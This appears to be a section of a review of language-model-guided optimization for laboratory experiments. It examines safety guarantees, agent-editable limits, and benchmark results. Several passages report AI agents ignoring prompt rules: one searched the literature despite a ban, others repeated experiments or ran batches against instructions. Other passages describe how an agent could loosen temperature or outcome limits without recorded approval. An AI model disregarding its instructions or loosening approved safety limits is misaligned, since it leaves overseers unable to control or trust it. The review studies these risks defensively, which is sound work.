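A forbidden experiment can have negative regret if it gives a higher yield than any permitted one. *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) counts negative regret as zero and keeps a separate running total of constraint violations. LLINBO does not keep a total of constraint violations.

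Regret is also averaged over a campaign, while accidents add up. The table applies the Transient schedule to Suzuki campaigns of three lengths. It assumes that every model-chosen run gives zero yield and has an independent 5% chance of causing an accident. It excludes the starting experiments.

| Rounds | Expected model-chosen runs | Average loss per round from those runs | Chance of at least one accident |
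|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5.8 points | 27% |
| 400 | 13 | 3.0 points | 48% |
| 1,600 | 26 | 1.6 points | 74% |

The guarantee looks better as the campaign gets longer, because it averages the bad runs with more good ones, but the chance of an accident grows. The calculation also assumes that the campaign continues after an accident, and a laboratory with a burst reactor may not be able to continue. Transient does not adjust after a near miss. Its proof requires a schedule fixed in advance, so a run that overheats in round 3 does not reduce the model's chance of choosing the experiment in round 4.

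Chang and colleagues formally claim only protection against regret. They set out to establish an upper bound on cumulative regret, and they prove one. Their informal language is looser. They cite safety-critical applications as a reason for caution about language models, and they describe Justify as a way to enable the models' "safe integration". In context, this means that the surrogate can be used to reject suggestions it predicts will perform poorly.

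Other researchers use "no-harm" in the same narrow sense. *BioBO* (2025), which plans biological experiments with a fading prior, uses the term to mean that the regret is at most a multiple of the ordinary optimizer's, and that this multiple approaches 1. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses it to mean that the influence of an expert's preferences fades, so even adversarial preferences cannot prevent the search from eventually doing as well as standard Bayesian optimization. These properties are useful, but a safety reviewer who saw "no-harm" in a software description could easily think it referred to chemical hazard.

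### What the experiments tested

The first tests used six standard mathematical functions with two to six variables. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, generated the suggestions. Each search ran for ten rounds per variable, and the original version of the study reports ten repetitions. All three LLINBO rules did better than both ordinary Bayesian optimization and the language model alone on every function, with the largest advantage in the early rounds.

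Some of that early advantage could have come from the starting points, which the language model chose for the hybrids but which were random for the ordinary optimizer. Chang's group later tested this with GPT-5 mini by giving an ordinary optimizer the model's starting points and no further advice. They used three functions with six to eight variables and 50 repetitions. The starting points helped that optimizer, but Transient and Constrained still had lower regret throughout, and Justify at least matched it. The model's later suggestions were therefore useful too. GPT-5 mini on its own was about as good as ordinary Bayesian optimization, a large improvement on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

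The more important tests of the no-harm claim are those in which the advice was bad. In one, the suggestions came from LLMP, which uses a language model's repeated predictions as the surrogate, and every search began with random points. On a six-variable function with many local peaks, LLMP alone never got close to the optimum. All three LLINBO rules eventually got close and performed about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization or better, as the theorem describes.

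The group also ran a stress test with random suggestions, which satisfy the theorem's assumptions as long as they come from X. This makes it a fair test of protection against useless advice. On a mathematical function, a useless suggestion only wastes a run, but in a real Grignard reactor, almost any random point from the running example's published box would be hazardous to run.

Another test varied the model's knowledge. The task was to tune a program that predicts a robot arm's position, and the table gives the reduction in the program's error, averaged over ten runs.

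| Rule | Full description | Results so far only |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Justify | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Constrained | 6.1% | 6.2% |

Transient, which runs the model's points without screening them, lost the most when the model had less information. The other two rules' results barely changed. That is good evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that these rules gained little from the model's background knowledge on this task. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points).

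The only physical experiment was in 3D printing. The group printed two plastic columns with a gap between them and tried to reduce stringing, the thin threads of plastic that a nozzle leaves as it crosses a gap. The five variables included the nozzle temperature, from 220 to 260 °C, and how far the printer pulls back the filament before moving. A program photographed each print and calculated the percentage of bright pixels in the gap. One early print, made with settings chosen by the ordinary optimizer, scored 15.9%.

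Each print took several hours, so the group compared only four methods, running each once for ten rounds. Transient used a different schedule here, p_t = 1 − 1/t, so the language model was certain to choose the first print and expected to choose about three of the ten. Transient ended with almost no stringing. Ordinary Bayesian optimization improved but ended with more stringing than Transient, and the two methods that relied on the language model alone showed no downward trend in stringing.

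Each method was run only once, so luck could explain their ranking. The prompt for the starting points also included the hint that lower nozzle temperatures reduce oozing, so the model's head start did not depend only on what it already knew. The optimizer received only the stringing percentage, so two settings could have had the same score even if one gave off more fumes. The study shows that the method can work on a real machine, but it did not test whether the method avoids hazards.

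### What a hazard guarantee would need

If a rule on conditions can exclude a hazard, the laboratory can enforce it by setting X equal to its safety envelope and applying the final membership test described earlier to every point, including the starting points. If the software replaces each invalid suggestion with a point in X, the agent is admissible and the regret theorem still applies. Regret is then measured against the best approved condition, which in the running example is not the best one in the published box.

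Limits on measured outcomes, such as a peak temperature, are harder to enforce. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes GoOSE, an add-on that comes close to providing the safety check LLINBO lacks. It takes suggestions from any algorithm, safe or not, and runs one only after certifying that it is safe. It certifies conditions much as SafeOpt does, by starting from a set known to be safe and expanding it.

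Suppose a language model suggests a jacket temperature of 75 °C, but the earlier runs certify only temperatures up to 68 °C. GoOSE first runs certified conditions, such as 68 °C, that could show whether 75 °C is safe. If these measurements extend the certified range to 75 °C, the laboratory runs the suggestion. If they show that GoOSE cannot certify 75 °C, the program discards the suggestion and requests another.

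Turchetta and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeOpt's, covering every experiment in the campaign. They measure regret against the best condition that the program can reach safely, not the best in X. The safety proof doesn't depend on how good the suggestions are, so a language model could supply them. They also prove that the add-on preserves the original algorithm's search guarantees, but this proof assumes that the algorithm always gives the same suggestion for the same data. LLINBO's language model doesn't, because the LLINBO group ran it at a setting that makes its answers partly random. The add-on would also have to screen the optimizer's own points, which can be just as dangerous as the model's.

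For the safety guarantee of GoOSE or SafeOpt to apply, the laboratory needs a sensor for the hazard, at least one starting condition known to be safe, and a bound on the norm of the safety function. If that bound is too small, the program may certify a dangerous experiment as safe. LLINBO also needs a norm bound, B, but if B is too small, the search may only lose some yield.

The bound is very difficult to obtain. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used rules of thumb instead of valid confidence bounds, which invalidates the theoretical guarantee. Turchetta's group similarly fixed the width of the confidence intervals at three standard deviations in their experiments and did not use the Lipschitz constant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications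 for control* (2025) concludes that ordinary engineering knowledge cannot currently supply a norm bound, so algorithms that depend on one cannot guarantee safety in practice.

Two algorithms offer partial answers. Fiedler and colleagues propose one whose safety depends on a Lipschitz constant rather than the norm. That constant is easier to interpret, but the earlier runaway example showed that it can be wrong with no sign of it in the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, using a deliberate overestimate, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. An estimate based on mild runs could also be wrong without warning, so chemists would have to check its assumptions before relying on it.

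A laboratory might accept a limited number of violations when the hazard is minor, such as a clogged tube or an impure batch. *VABO* (2021) gives the optimizer a budget of violations for the whole campaign and lets the user count more serious violations more heavily. A budget of zero makes the problem resemble safe optimization, and an unlimited budget makes it ordinary constrained optimization. For a possible explosion, the budget would have to be zero, so the difficulties described above would apply again.

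A fading schedule such as LLINBO's is one way to rely less on a language model over time. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review many such methods and conclude that these methods can reduce how often a model's errors affect a system. For errors that matter even when rare, they recommend an independently verified mechanism that works regardless of the model's reliability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid, but a program that checked every plan against the rules could stop the rest. When GPT-4 did the checking instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans.

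In a chemistry laboratory, the equivalent could be a fixed filter on conditions, a temperature cut-off wired separately from the optimizer, or a relief valve. Each has to suit the hazard. A cut-off that turns off the heating can prevent slow overheating, but it will not stop a Grignard reagent from reacting with water already in the flask.

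## What happens when the language model can set or change the limits?

The protection a filter or final check provides depends on the limits it applies, and the membership proof assumes that X stays the same throughout the campaign. Some newer systems let a language model write the limits or edit them between experiments. Every experiment the optimizer selects can then fall within the current X, even if X no longer matches what the safety reviewers approved.

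### Limits inferred from a process description

Engineers sometimes want to optimize a process before anyone has worked out its operating ranges. In *LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach*, Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to fill in the missing ranges. They tested this on a simulated hydrodealkylation process, which turns toluene and hydrogen into benzene and methane. The search had four variables: the outlet temperature of the heater before the reactor, the temperatures of two flash drums (vessels that separate vapour from liquid), and the pressure drop at the second drum.

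The system consists of five agents, each with its own prompt. The ContextAgent reads a short description of the equipment and the feeds and writes a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The other four search within those limits: one passes on the user's starting values, one checks proposals against the limits, one runs the simulator, and one suggests the next change. The system has no surrogate model, so it does not do Bayesian optimization, but a Bayesian optimizer could search within the same limits.

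The model's answers vary, so the group ran the ContextAgent five times and averaged the limits. The last column of the table gives the values allowed in all five trials.

| Variable | Lower limits | Upper limits | Averaged range | Allowed in all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater temperature | 773–873 K | 950–1,023 K | 827–975 K | 873–950 K |
| First drum temperature | 290–330 K | 330–420 K | 306–370 K | 330 K only |
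| Second drum temperature | 280–330 K | 340–413 K | 307–367 K | 330–340 K |
| Pressure drop | 10–50 kPa | 200–240 kPa | 28–216 kPa | 50–200 kPa |

Zeng's group could compare only the heater range with industrial practice, because they found no published ranges for the other three variables. Industry uses 773 to 977 K. The averaged upper limit is within 2 K of the industrial one, and the lower limit is 54 K too high. The match is good, but it depended on averaging. One trial set the upper limit at 1,023 K, although the model's own overview of the process gives about 1,000 K as the limit for common furnace tubes. A laboratory that asked the model only once could have received that higher limit.

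The pressure limits came partly from the prompt, which is inconsistent. It sets a maximum drop of 240 kPa but then allows values of up to 250 kPa. The model's overview repeats 250 kPa as the vessel's mechanical limit. Liquid enters the drum at about 350 kPa, so a drop of 240 kPa leaves it at 110 kPa, slightly above atmospheric pressure, while a drop of 250 kPa leaves it at 100 kPa, slightly below. At 100 kPa, a leak could draw air into a vessel full of benzene vapour. None of the five trials exceeded 240 kPa. The published average of the five upper limits is also slightly wrong, at 216 kPa instead of 212 kPa.

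An average can also permit conditions that some trials ruled out. For the first drum, the averaged range spans 64 degrees, but the ranges from the five trials overlap at only one temperature. The overlap would be a more cautious choice for a safety limit, though it would not remove a mistake that all five trials share. Such a mistake is quite possible when they all come from the same model.

The group also tried taking the ranges from documents instead of the model's memory, but that version had difficulty producing a complete set of ranges. A better version would be useful for safety, because a reviewer can look up a sourced limit.

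### What a wrong range would do

The agents needed 21 to 43 iterations and at most 20 minutes, while a grid search of 10,000 combinations took 10.5 hours. Compared with the grid search, their lowest operating cost was about 2% higher and their highest benzene output was 6% lower. But the grid search and IPOPT, a standard gradient-based solver, used the same averaged ranges as the agents, so this comparison covers only the search methods and does not test the limits.

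The limits strongly influenced the answers. The grid search and IPOPT both found the lowest cost at a heater temperature of 827.2 K, which is the lower limit, so a lower limit would probably have produced a cheaper "optimum". The simulator cannot show whether that optimum would work, because it assumes that the reactor converts 75% of the toluene at any temperature and does not model damage to furnace tubes. A range that was far too cold or too hot would therefore still have produced plausible results.

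In a plant, a range that is too narrow wastes money, and one that is too wide can damage equipment or cause a fire. The type of failure depends on what people approved. If reviewers have approved the Suzuki coupling up to 80 °C and a language model sets the software's upper limit to 100 °C, that is a leak. If the reviewers instead approve the model's 100 °C limit without noticing that it is dangerous, the result is an uncovered hazard, and no later check will catch it. A laboratory that loads the model's range without review has a search space but no safety envelope.

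In this system, a language-model agent also checks each proposal against the limits. The check compares four numbers with eight limits, which a few lines of code would do more reliably.

### Sara and lenz

Brunzema and colleagues built the running example to test a system in which a language model can edit the search as it runs. Sara, the language-model agent, operates a Bayesian optimizer called lenz by typing commands. An ordinary optimizer runs the highest-scoring condition in the active search region, a part of X. In this system, that condition is only a proposal, which Sara may adopt, refine or override with its own. The membership proof covers the experiment only if Sara adopts the proposal unchanged and X is right.

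Between experiments, Sara can get predictions from lenz, compare its own candidates with the optimizer's, narrow the search region or change the acquisition function. It can also choose which measured outcomes count as objectives and which as constraints. The optimizer keeps all earlier results after these changes, so the search does not have to start again.

The group tested the system on all four simulated reactions in the running example. Two were described earlier, and the others are the Mizoroki–Heck reaction, which joins an aryl halide to an alkene, and the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling. The table gives the median final regret in percentage points of yield after 40 runs, with ten random seeds per method.

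| Reaction | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | Sara with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mizoroki–Heck | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grignard | 7.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

LLAMBO here is a simplified version in which the model names each experiment directly. LLAMBO received the same description of the reaction as Sara, while Ax received none. The medians don't show that some results overlap. For the Grignard reaction, the middle half of Sara's searches with Opus ended 0.7 to 6.2 points short of the optimum, compared with 2.4 to 10.5 for Ax.

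Editable limits probably contributed little to these results. The group counted Sara's commands in the Buchwald–Hartwig searches and found that Sara rarely made a lasting change to the search region. Instead, it asked for suggestions close to the best condition so far or within a region chosen for that one request. The surrogate may not have mattered much either. When the group hid it from the agent, the final results on the reaction tasks were comparable. The group attributes this to the simulator's formula, in which the variables act almost independently, so an agent can tune them one at a time. The surrogate clearly helped on random functions with strong interactions between variables. The results for the four reactions are mainly evidence that chemical knowledge is useful when an agent can also learn from each run.

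### Which limits does lenz enforce?

The reference sheet that Sara receives for lenz describes the commands and lists common errors. The table summarizes which limits it states.

| Stage | What Sara can do | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Declare the original domain and any outcome constraints | None on the values |
| A single suggestion | Restrict lenz to part of the domain | The region must lie inside the original domain |
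| Rest of the campaign | Change the active search region | The region must lie inside the original domain |
| Outcome constraints | Set or replace upper and lower limits | None on loosening |
| Experiment | Submit a condition, run it and report the result | A reported result must match a submitted condition |

The rule about the original domain offers protection because lenz returns an error if Sara tries to set a region that extends beyond it. Sara can apparently widen a region it has already narrowed, because the rule compares the new region with the original domain, not the current one.

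However, Sara itself declares the original domain, using the task description. For the Suzuki coupling, the published description gives a temperature range of 0 to 150 °C. If the safety reviewers have approved only temperatures up to 80 °C, the rule will protect the wrong limit unless someone puts 80 °C into the description and Sara copies it correctly. Sara is instructed to ask a person if any bounds are missing and to compare the finished set-up with the intended problem, but both checks rely on the same model that may have made the mistake.

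Outcome constraints have less protection. The sheet lets Sara update them and contains no rule against raising an upper limit. If a laboratory entered a maximum peak temperature of 100 °C as an outcome constraint, a single command could change it to 120 °C.

The sheet also does not mention a bounds check on the conditions that Sara submits. Its list of errors includes a search region outside the original domain and a result for a condition that Sara never submitted, but not a submitted condition outside the domain. This omission does not prove that the software lacks the check. The formal description of the method requires every experiment to come from X, and the program may well enforce this. A laboratory could test it by submitting 200 °C to a study with an upper limit of 150 °C.

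Even a strict check at that point would not be enough, because Sara runs the experiments itself, using its command-line access to start the evaluation program. The sheet also lets Sara submit a condition and its result together after a run, so lenz could detect a forbidden experiment only afterwards. The final membership test therefore has to be in the program that controls the reactor, where Sara cannot change it.

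Sara also reports the measurements to lenz, so an outcome constraint on peak temperature would depend on the model copying the right number from the right sensor. The system prompt forbids invented results and changes to the experiment's code, but a model might not follow such instructions. Brunzema's group saw this with a less important rule, which told the agent to reason about each result before the next run. The agent still sometimes requested suggestions in batches or automatic loops. The group concluded that full enforcement would require restrictions in the software.

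### When a ceiling moves from 500 to 700

Brunzema and colleagues show a user changing the limits during a simulated computing task. Sara had to choose settings for training a neural network, such as its width, depth and amount of data. It had to minimize the network's prediction error while using at most 500 petaFLOP of computation (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). After about 20 runs, the user wrote that they wanted the whole trade-off between error and computation, from 200 to 700 petaFLOP.

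Sara made computation a second objective, replaced the upper limit of 500 with a range of 200 to 700, and switched to an acquisition function for two objectives. It kept the earlier results and continued the search. With an ordinary optimizer, the user would have had to reconfigure the search by hand. Avoiding that work is a benefit, and exceeding a computing budget only costs money.

The ceiling was raised because a user asked for it, but the command would have been the same if Sara had decided alone. According to the documentation, the command contains the name of the measured outcome and the new limits, but has no field for who approved them. The event log that lenz keeps therefore can't get the approver's name from the command, and only the conversation shows that a person was involved.

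The conversation is weak evidence of approval, because the user's message could mean that the manager had authorized runs of up to 700 petaFLOP or only that the manager wanted to see that part of the curve. Sara treated it as a new limit. As formally described, the method also accepts instructions from either a person or another agent, and later instructions can override earlier ones. In a laboratory, a second language model could therefore raise a temperature limit just as a safety officer could.

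The laboratory needs a record that the agent cannot write, so that it can tell an authorized change from one the agent made alone. A person would log in, enter the old and new limits, and confirm the change. The software would refuse any looser limit without a matching record. The record has to exist before the command takes effect, because the agent could use the new limit within seconds.

### Limits that people approve

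*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with much less authority. It operates a liquid chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components by their mass. Before a campaign, the agent drafts limits covering the goal, the measurement method, the sample volume, the wells it may measure and the maximum number of injections. A person then approves or rejects the draft. Once a separate switch allows the agent to start runs, it can choose and interpret measurements without asking each time.

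Several programs check every request before it reaches the instrument. The agent's own software first compares the request with the approved limits and confirms that the switch is on and the emergency stop is off. A record service then checks that the sample exists and belongs to the user's project. A service on the instrument's computer checks that the measurement method is on an approved list, that the queue has room and that nobody else is using the instrument. According to the group, the agent cannot bypass these checks. It cannot approve its own campaign, select a well outside the list or exceed the injection limit.

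The group tested the system on a reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine to make an orange dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared all 28 wells by hand. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, analysed the results and identified failed samples. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

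Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant. Its best well, with four equivalents, reached about 30% of the theoretical yield. Oxone and two bleach-based systems produced at most about 8% as much dye as that well, and ammonium persulfate and hydrogen peroxide about 1% or less. An independent analysis of the same measurements also found permanganate to be the best, and comparison with a pure sample confirmed the dye's identity. The bleach systems used up nearly all the starting material, so an agent that looked only at how much had reacted could have wrongly chosen one of them. Each condition had only one well, and two wells gave no usable data, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

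During the campaign, the software refused or postponed 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The same request repeated | 3 |
| Well already in the queue | 3 |
| Campaign already exists | 2 |
| Another session using the instrument | 2 |
| Agent not yet allowed to start runs | 1 |
| Queue full | 1 |

The refusal most relevant to safety came when the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had turned on the switch. The agent then posted the request for the researcher to review. No request used an unapproved method, and no refusal involved the injection limit. The campaign therefore tested the checks against ordinary mistakes, but not against an agent that persistently tried to get around them. The group did not test the emergency stop either.

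The researcher wanted every well measured, so the campaign could not show how well the agent chooses when injections are scarce. The group therefore replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with Claude Opus 5. With a limit of eight or more injections, the agent always identified the best well, typically measuring it around the seventh injection. A random order would reach it at injection 14.5 on average. With a limit of 28, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at injection 21. This was a single campaign, but it suggests a limit can affect how an agent searches as well as how many injections it can make. The group did not compare the agent with a Bayesian optimizer.

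The real campaign also showed that an approved limit could change without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher raised it to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record. The change did no harm, because a person had asked for it and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. The instrument made another 12 injections outside the campaign, which did not count toward the limit. The total was therefore 32, more than even the higher limit.

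Liu and colleagues plan to let the agent choose the next reaction as well. An extra reaction could be dangerous, unlike an extra injection, which wastes a little time and sample. They state that their checks are operational and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. In this screen, the best result came from the largest amount of permanganate, a strong oxidant, so an agent seeking a higher yield might well ask for more. The quantities are tiny, at 0.2 millilitres per well, but permanganate can ignite organic material, and an approved list of wells and methods would not prevent the agent from proposing a dangerous amount. The group suggests adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

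### Letting a model tighten but not loosen

A laboratory can keep much of the benefit of adaptable limits by letting the language model tighten them but not loosen them. Let E be the safety envelope and R_t the region that the model requests in round t. The software then searches

B_t = E ∩ R_t,

the part of the request that lies inside the envelope. If the model requests temperatures up to 120 °C in the Suzuki example, the software still stops at 80 °C. The model can narrow the search to 40–60 °C and later return to 80 °C, because it is only undoing its own restriction. If no part of the request lies inside E, the program keeps the previous region.

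The same idea works for rules that a box cannot express. The software accepts a condition only if both the approved rule and the model's rule allow it, so even a badly written rule from the model can only remove conditions. For a ceiling on a measured outcome, the software uses the lower of the approved and requested values. In the computing example, the software would have accepted the new minimum of 200 petaFLOP but kept the maximum at 500 until an authorized person approved 700.

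The burden of approval depends on how often a search needs to go beyond its approved limits. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization. In a computer search for laser molecules, the agent started with 360 candidates and used a fixed rule to expand the set to 2,592, while the operator kept control over expansion. All the candidates came from a catalogue of more than 460,000 possible combinations. If reviewers had approved the whole catalogue in advance, this expansion would have needed no further approval. The laboratory must therefore distinguish the small starting region, which the agent may enlarge, from the surrounding envelope that the agent must stay within.

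The same agent also adjusted mixtures of ethanol and a detergent to reach a target contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The optimizer suggested 60% ethanol, but the available solutions could reach only about 50%. The agent lowered the ethanol limit to 50% with the operator's approval. It could have made this change without waiting for approval under a tighten-only rule.

Tightening the limits can also be a mistake. The program had recorded the impossible mixture as the worst possible result, and the optimizer's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. The best result, 67.8° against a target of 65°, eventually came from the new maximum of about 50% ethanol. The penalty had in effect excluded a good region for eight suggestions, which wasted experiments but did not expose anyone to a new hazard.

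When a search needs to go beyond the limits, it has to wait for a person. The oxidant agent worked for eight and a half hours without messages, and a request to exceed a limit during that time would have gone unanswered. The agent could still have continued within the limits, so the laboratory would have lost some efficiency. That seems a small loss when the alternative is an unreviewed experiment overnight.

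Tightening the limits is especially useful when the model identifies a hazard that people missed, such as water in the Grignard search. Under the formula above, however, the model could later remove that restriction. The software should therefore store hazard rules separately from the search region and keep them until a person removes them. Otherwise, a later prompt or a different model could restore the dangerous conditions by enlarging the search region.

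Narrowing the search region can make a search less safe. If the model narrows the Suzuki search from 0–80 °C to 78–80 °C, every experiment takes place close to the 80 °C limit. The pruning in *ChemBOMAS* could similarly concentrate a search on the more hazardous part of its space. The tighten-only rule permits these experiments because they are all inside the envelope. The reviewers therefore have to choose limits that remain safe even if the laboratory runs every experiment at those limits.

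A model could also loosen a limit without changing its number. If it can redefine "temperature" as the temperature of the heating jacket instead of the reaction mixture, a limit of 80 °C will permit a hotter reaction. The people who approve the limits should therefore also fix the variables, units and sensors, and the software that enforces the limits should run where the agent cannot edit it. Müller and colleagues use a separate service of this kind for their flow-chemistry robot. It rejects conditions that the equipment cannot run, and a technician must log in on site and certify the vial arrangement before any chemistry can begin. *Agentic-MatriBO* (2026) uses a similar division in software, where a language model proposes how to search and fixed checks determine which candidates go forward.

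A person who approves a looser limit still needs evidence that does not come from the model. Suppose an agent asks to raise the Suzuki limit from 80 to 100 °C and argues fluently that this will be safe at 3 bar. Pure THF boils only slightly above 100 °C at that pressure, so the change would remove almost all of the original margin. A reviewer who accepted the argument would be relying on the model's judgement, but the approval record would look the same as one based on a boiling-point calculation and a measurement of the reaction's heat.

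## What have experiments measured, and what do they leave unmeasured?

Published tests mostly measure how quickly a method finds a high yield. Language models now do well on this measure, sometimes without any optimizer, which gives laboratories a reason to hand them more of the work. A safety reviewer would also want to know how often the models propose forbidden conditions and how often laboratories then run them, but there is still little evidence on either.

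### Six sets of reactions

The broadest comparison comes from MacKnight and colleagues, who used six published sets of reactions. In each set, chemists had already tested every combination of the listed options, so a program could look up the result of any experiment instead of running it. The smallest set, an amide coupling, has 648 combinations, and the largest, a Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, has 4,608. None of the variables are continuous, and concentration, where it varies, has only two permitted values.

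The group compared 18 language-model configurations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with random choice and six versions of a Bayesian optimizer. The six versions combined three acquisition functions with two ways of describing the chemicals, as bare labels or by calculated molecular properties. Each method ran 20 campaigns per dataset, and each campaign allowed 20 suggestions, made one at a time. The language models received the names of the chemicals and all earlier results, and chose without a surrogate.

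The table shows the best result of a typical (median) campaign. The ranges run from the worst version or model to the best.

| Dataset | Random choice | Bayesian optimizers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 100% | 100% | 87–100% |
| Suzuki coupling, yield | 94% | 90–96% | 93–97% |
| Reductive amination | 99% | 73–100% | 97–100% |
| Amide coupling | 91% | 89–93% | 93–99% |
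| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling | 84% | 75–89% | 81–99% |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 58% | 64–75% | 41–69% |

Language models most clearly outperformed the optimizers on the amide and Buchwald–Hartwig couplings. On the amide coupling, 16 of the 18 language model configurations reached 98.8%, while no optimizer exceeded 92.8%. On the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98.9%, compared with 89.4% for the best optimizer. The optimizers did better on the Chan–Lam coupling, where the score combines the yield of the wanted product with its selectivity over an unwanted one.

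Some of these wins are less impressive given how well random choice did. In the reductive amination, twenty random experiments reached 99%, while the three optimizers that used bare labels reached only 73% to 76%. In the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, five of the six optimizers did worse than random choice. Random choice is therefore a more informative baseline than these optimizers. Eleven of the 18 language-model configurations did significantly better than random choice, the best of them by 15 percentage points.

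One likely reason for the optimizers' trouble is that they kept returning to the same few options. MacKnight's group measured this with the normalized Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log n,

where n is the number of options for a variable and p_j is the share of a campaign's experiments that used option j. A campaign that always uses the same ligand has an entropy of 0, and one that uses every ligand equally often has an entropy of 1. Language models had the higher entropy on most datasets. Wide sampling helps a search when good conditions are rare. It could also make a laboratory more likely to come across a dangerous pair of reagents that no rule excludes.

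The Chan–Lam coupling was the hardest for the language models, and four configurations did significantly worse than random choice. The dataset has about three measurements for each set of conditions, and these often differ. The language models looked much better when each set was scored by its best measurement than by its worst, which suggests that they gave too much weight to a single high result. Several models improved after reading the paper that introduced the dataset, but that paper reports the best conditions, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the models would handle new chemistry.

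### How well did the models follow rules?

MacKnight's group gave each model the complete list of valid options and used function calling, in which a model fills in specified fields with permitted values, to keep its suggestions to that list. The models still sometimes entered something else, and the program then recorded the result as missing and counted the suggestion against the budget.

In this study, a suggestion is invalid if the dataset has no result for it. The datasets cover every combination of the listed options, so every invalid suggestion is out-of-space, with a value that is missing or not on the list. The supporting information plots the number of invalid suggestions per campaign for each model and dataset. The plot covers about 43,000 suggestions (18 configurations, six datasets and 400 suggestions for each pairing), so it is probably the nearest thing to a leak statistic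 in this literature. It does not separate invalid suggestions by type, but a safety reviewer would care whether the model had misspelled "toluene" or named a solvent that reacts with the base. The group has published the full record of its campaigns, so other researchers could sort the invalid suggestions themselves.

Yield scores do little to expose invalid suggestions. A model that makes one invalid suggestion in 20 still has 19 chances to find a good condition, and it may finish with an excellent yield. In a laboratory without a final check, the invalid suggestion could cause an accident.

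The prompt also included an instruction never to repeat an experiment, but the software did not enforce it. Several models complied, but others repeated experiments often, settled early on mediocre conditions and ended with poor results. The optimizer never repeated an experiment, because its program scores only untested conditions. The group measured repetition by counting the different conditions suggested at least twice in a campaign, so a model that proposed one condition ten times would score only 1. If that condition had overheated the reactor, a reviewer would also need the total number of times the model proposed it.

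Cissé and colleagues tested another kind of rule in their simulated hydrogen experiments by attaching a document that instructed GPT-5 not to search the literature. The model complied throughout in only 10 of 20 runs. It had followed the instruction not to add dyes in all 10 of its runs with that rule, so compliance with one rule does not reliably predict compliance with another. The searches did not noticeably change the final results, so the yield scores would not have revealed the violations. Switching off the search tool would have enforced the search ban completely.

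### Familiar problems in disguise

A language model may do well on a published dataset partly because it saw the results during training. MacKnight's group doubts that this explains their findings, since the models did well on the amide coupling, whose data were probably too recent to be in the training set. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) tested the effect of familiarity more directly by disguising well-known problems.

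The researchers used five standard mathematical functions for testing optimizers. To disguise a function, they shuffled the order of its variables, reversed some of them at random, and stretched each one unevenly by raising it to a power between 0.5 and 2. They also rescaled and shifted the output. Each search could evaluate 120 points, in batches of one, two or four, and they repeated it five times.

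Claude Opus 5 beat a standard Bayesian optimizer on most of the ten tasks (five functions, each in a plain and a disguised version) at every batch size. On the plain versions of two functions, Ackley and Rastrigin, it found the exact optimum in every repetition when it chose one point at a time. It recognized these functions from the first few values and could then use prior knowledge of where their peaks lie. On the disguised versions it no longer found the exact optimum, while the Bayesian optimizer did about equally well on both versions. The model still recognized the shape of the disguised Branin function, which is simple and has three equally good optima.

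The language model also performed worse with larger batches. On the disguised version of a three-variable function, its average regret rose from about 0.000001 with single points to 0.011 with batches of four. Both values are small, but the Bayesian optimizer's results hardly depended on batch size. This weakness could matter in robotic laboratories, which often run experiments in batches.

In chemistry, hiding the names of the reagents would make for an unfair test of a language model, because its knowledge of those names is the reason for using it. Still, the results on disguised functions suggest that a model may do worse on new reactions, for which it cannot recall where the optimum lies. When Cissé and colleagues attached the data from the original robotic campaign to the prompt, a hybrid with GPT-5.2 chose the best possible mixture in its first experiment in 18 of 20 runs. This shows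 a useful ability to find answers in supplied data, but it does not measure optimization.

The models did better at molecular design, which Hu's group also tested. The task was to write molecules that score highly on 23 computer programs, which measure properties such as similarity to a known drug. Each search could score 210 molecules. Averaged over the 23 programs, the ten best molecules scored 0.596 for Opus 5 and 0.590 for GenMol, a specialist model trained on small molecules. But GenMol often found good molecules sooner, and it came first on 13 of the programs by a measure that rewards speed. ExLLM, which adds software for this task to a language model, scored highest at 0.738.

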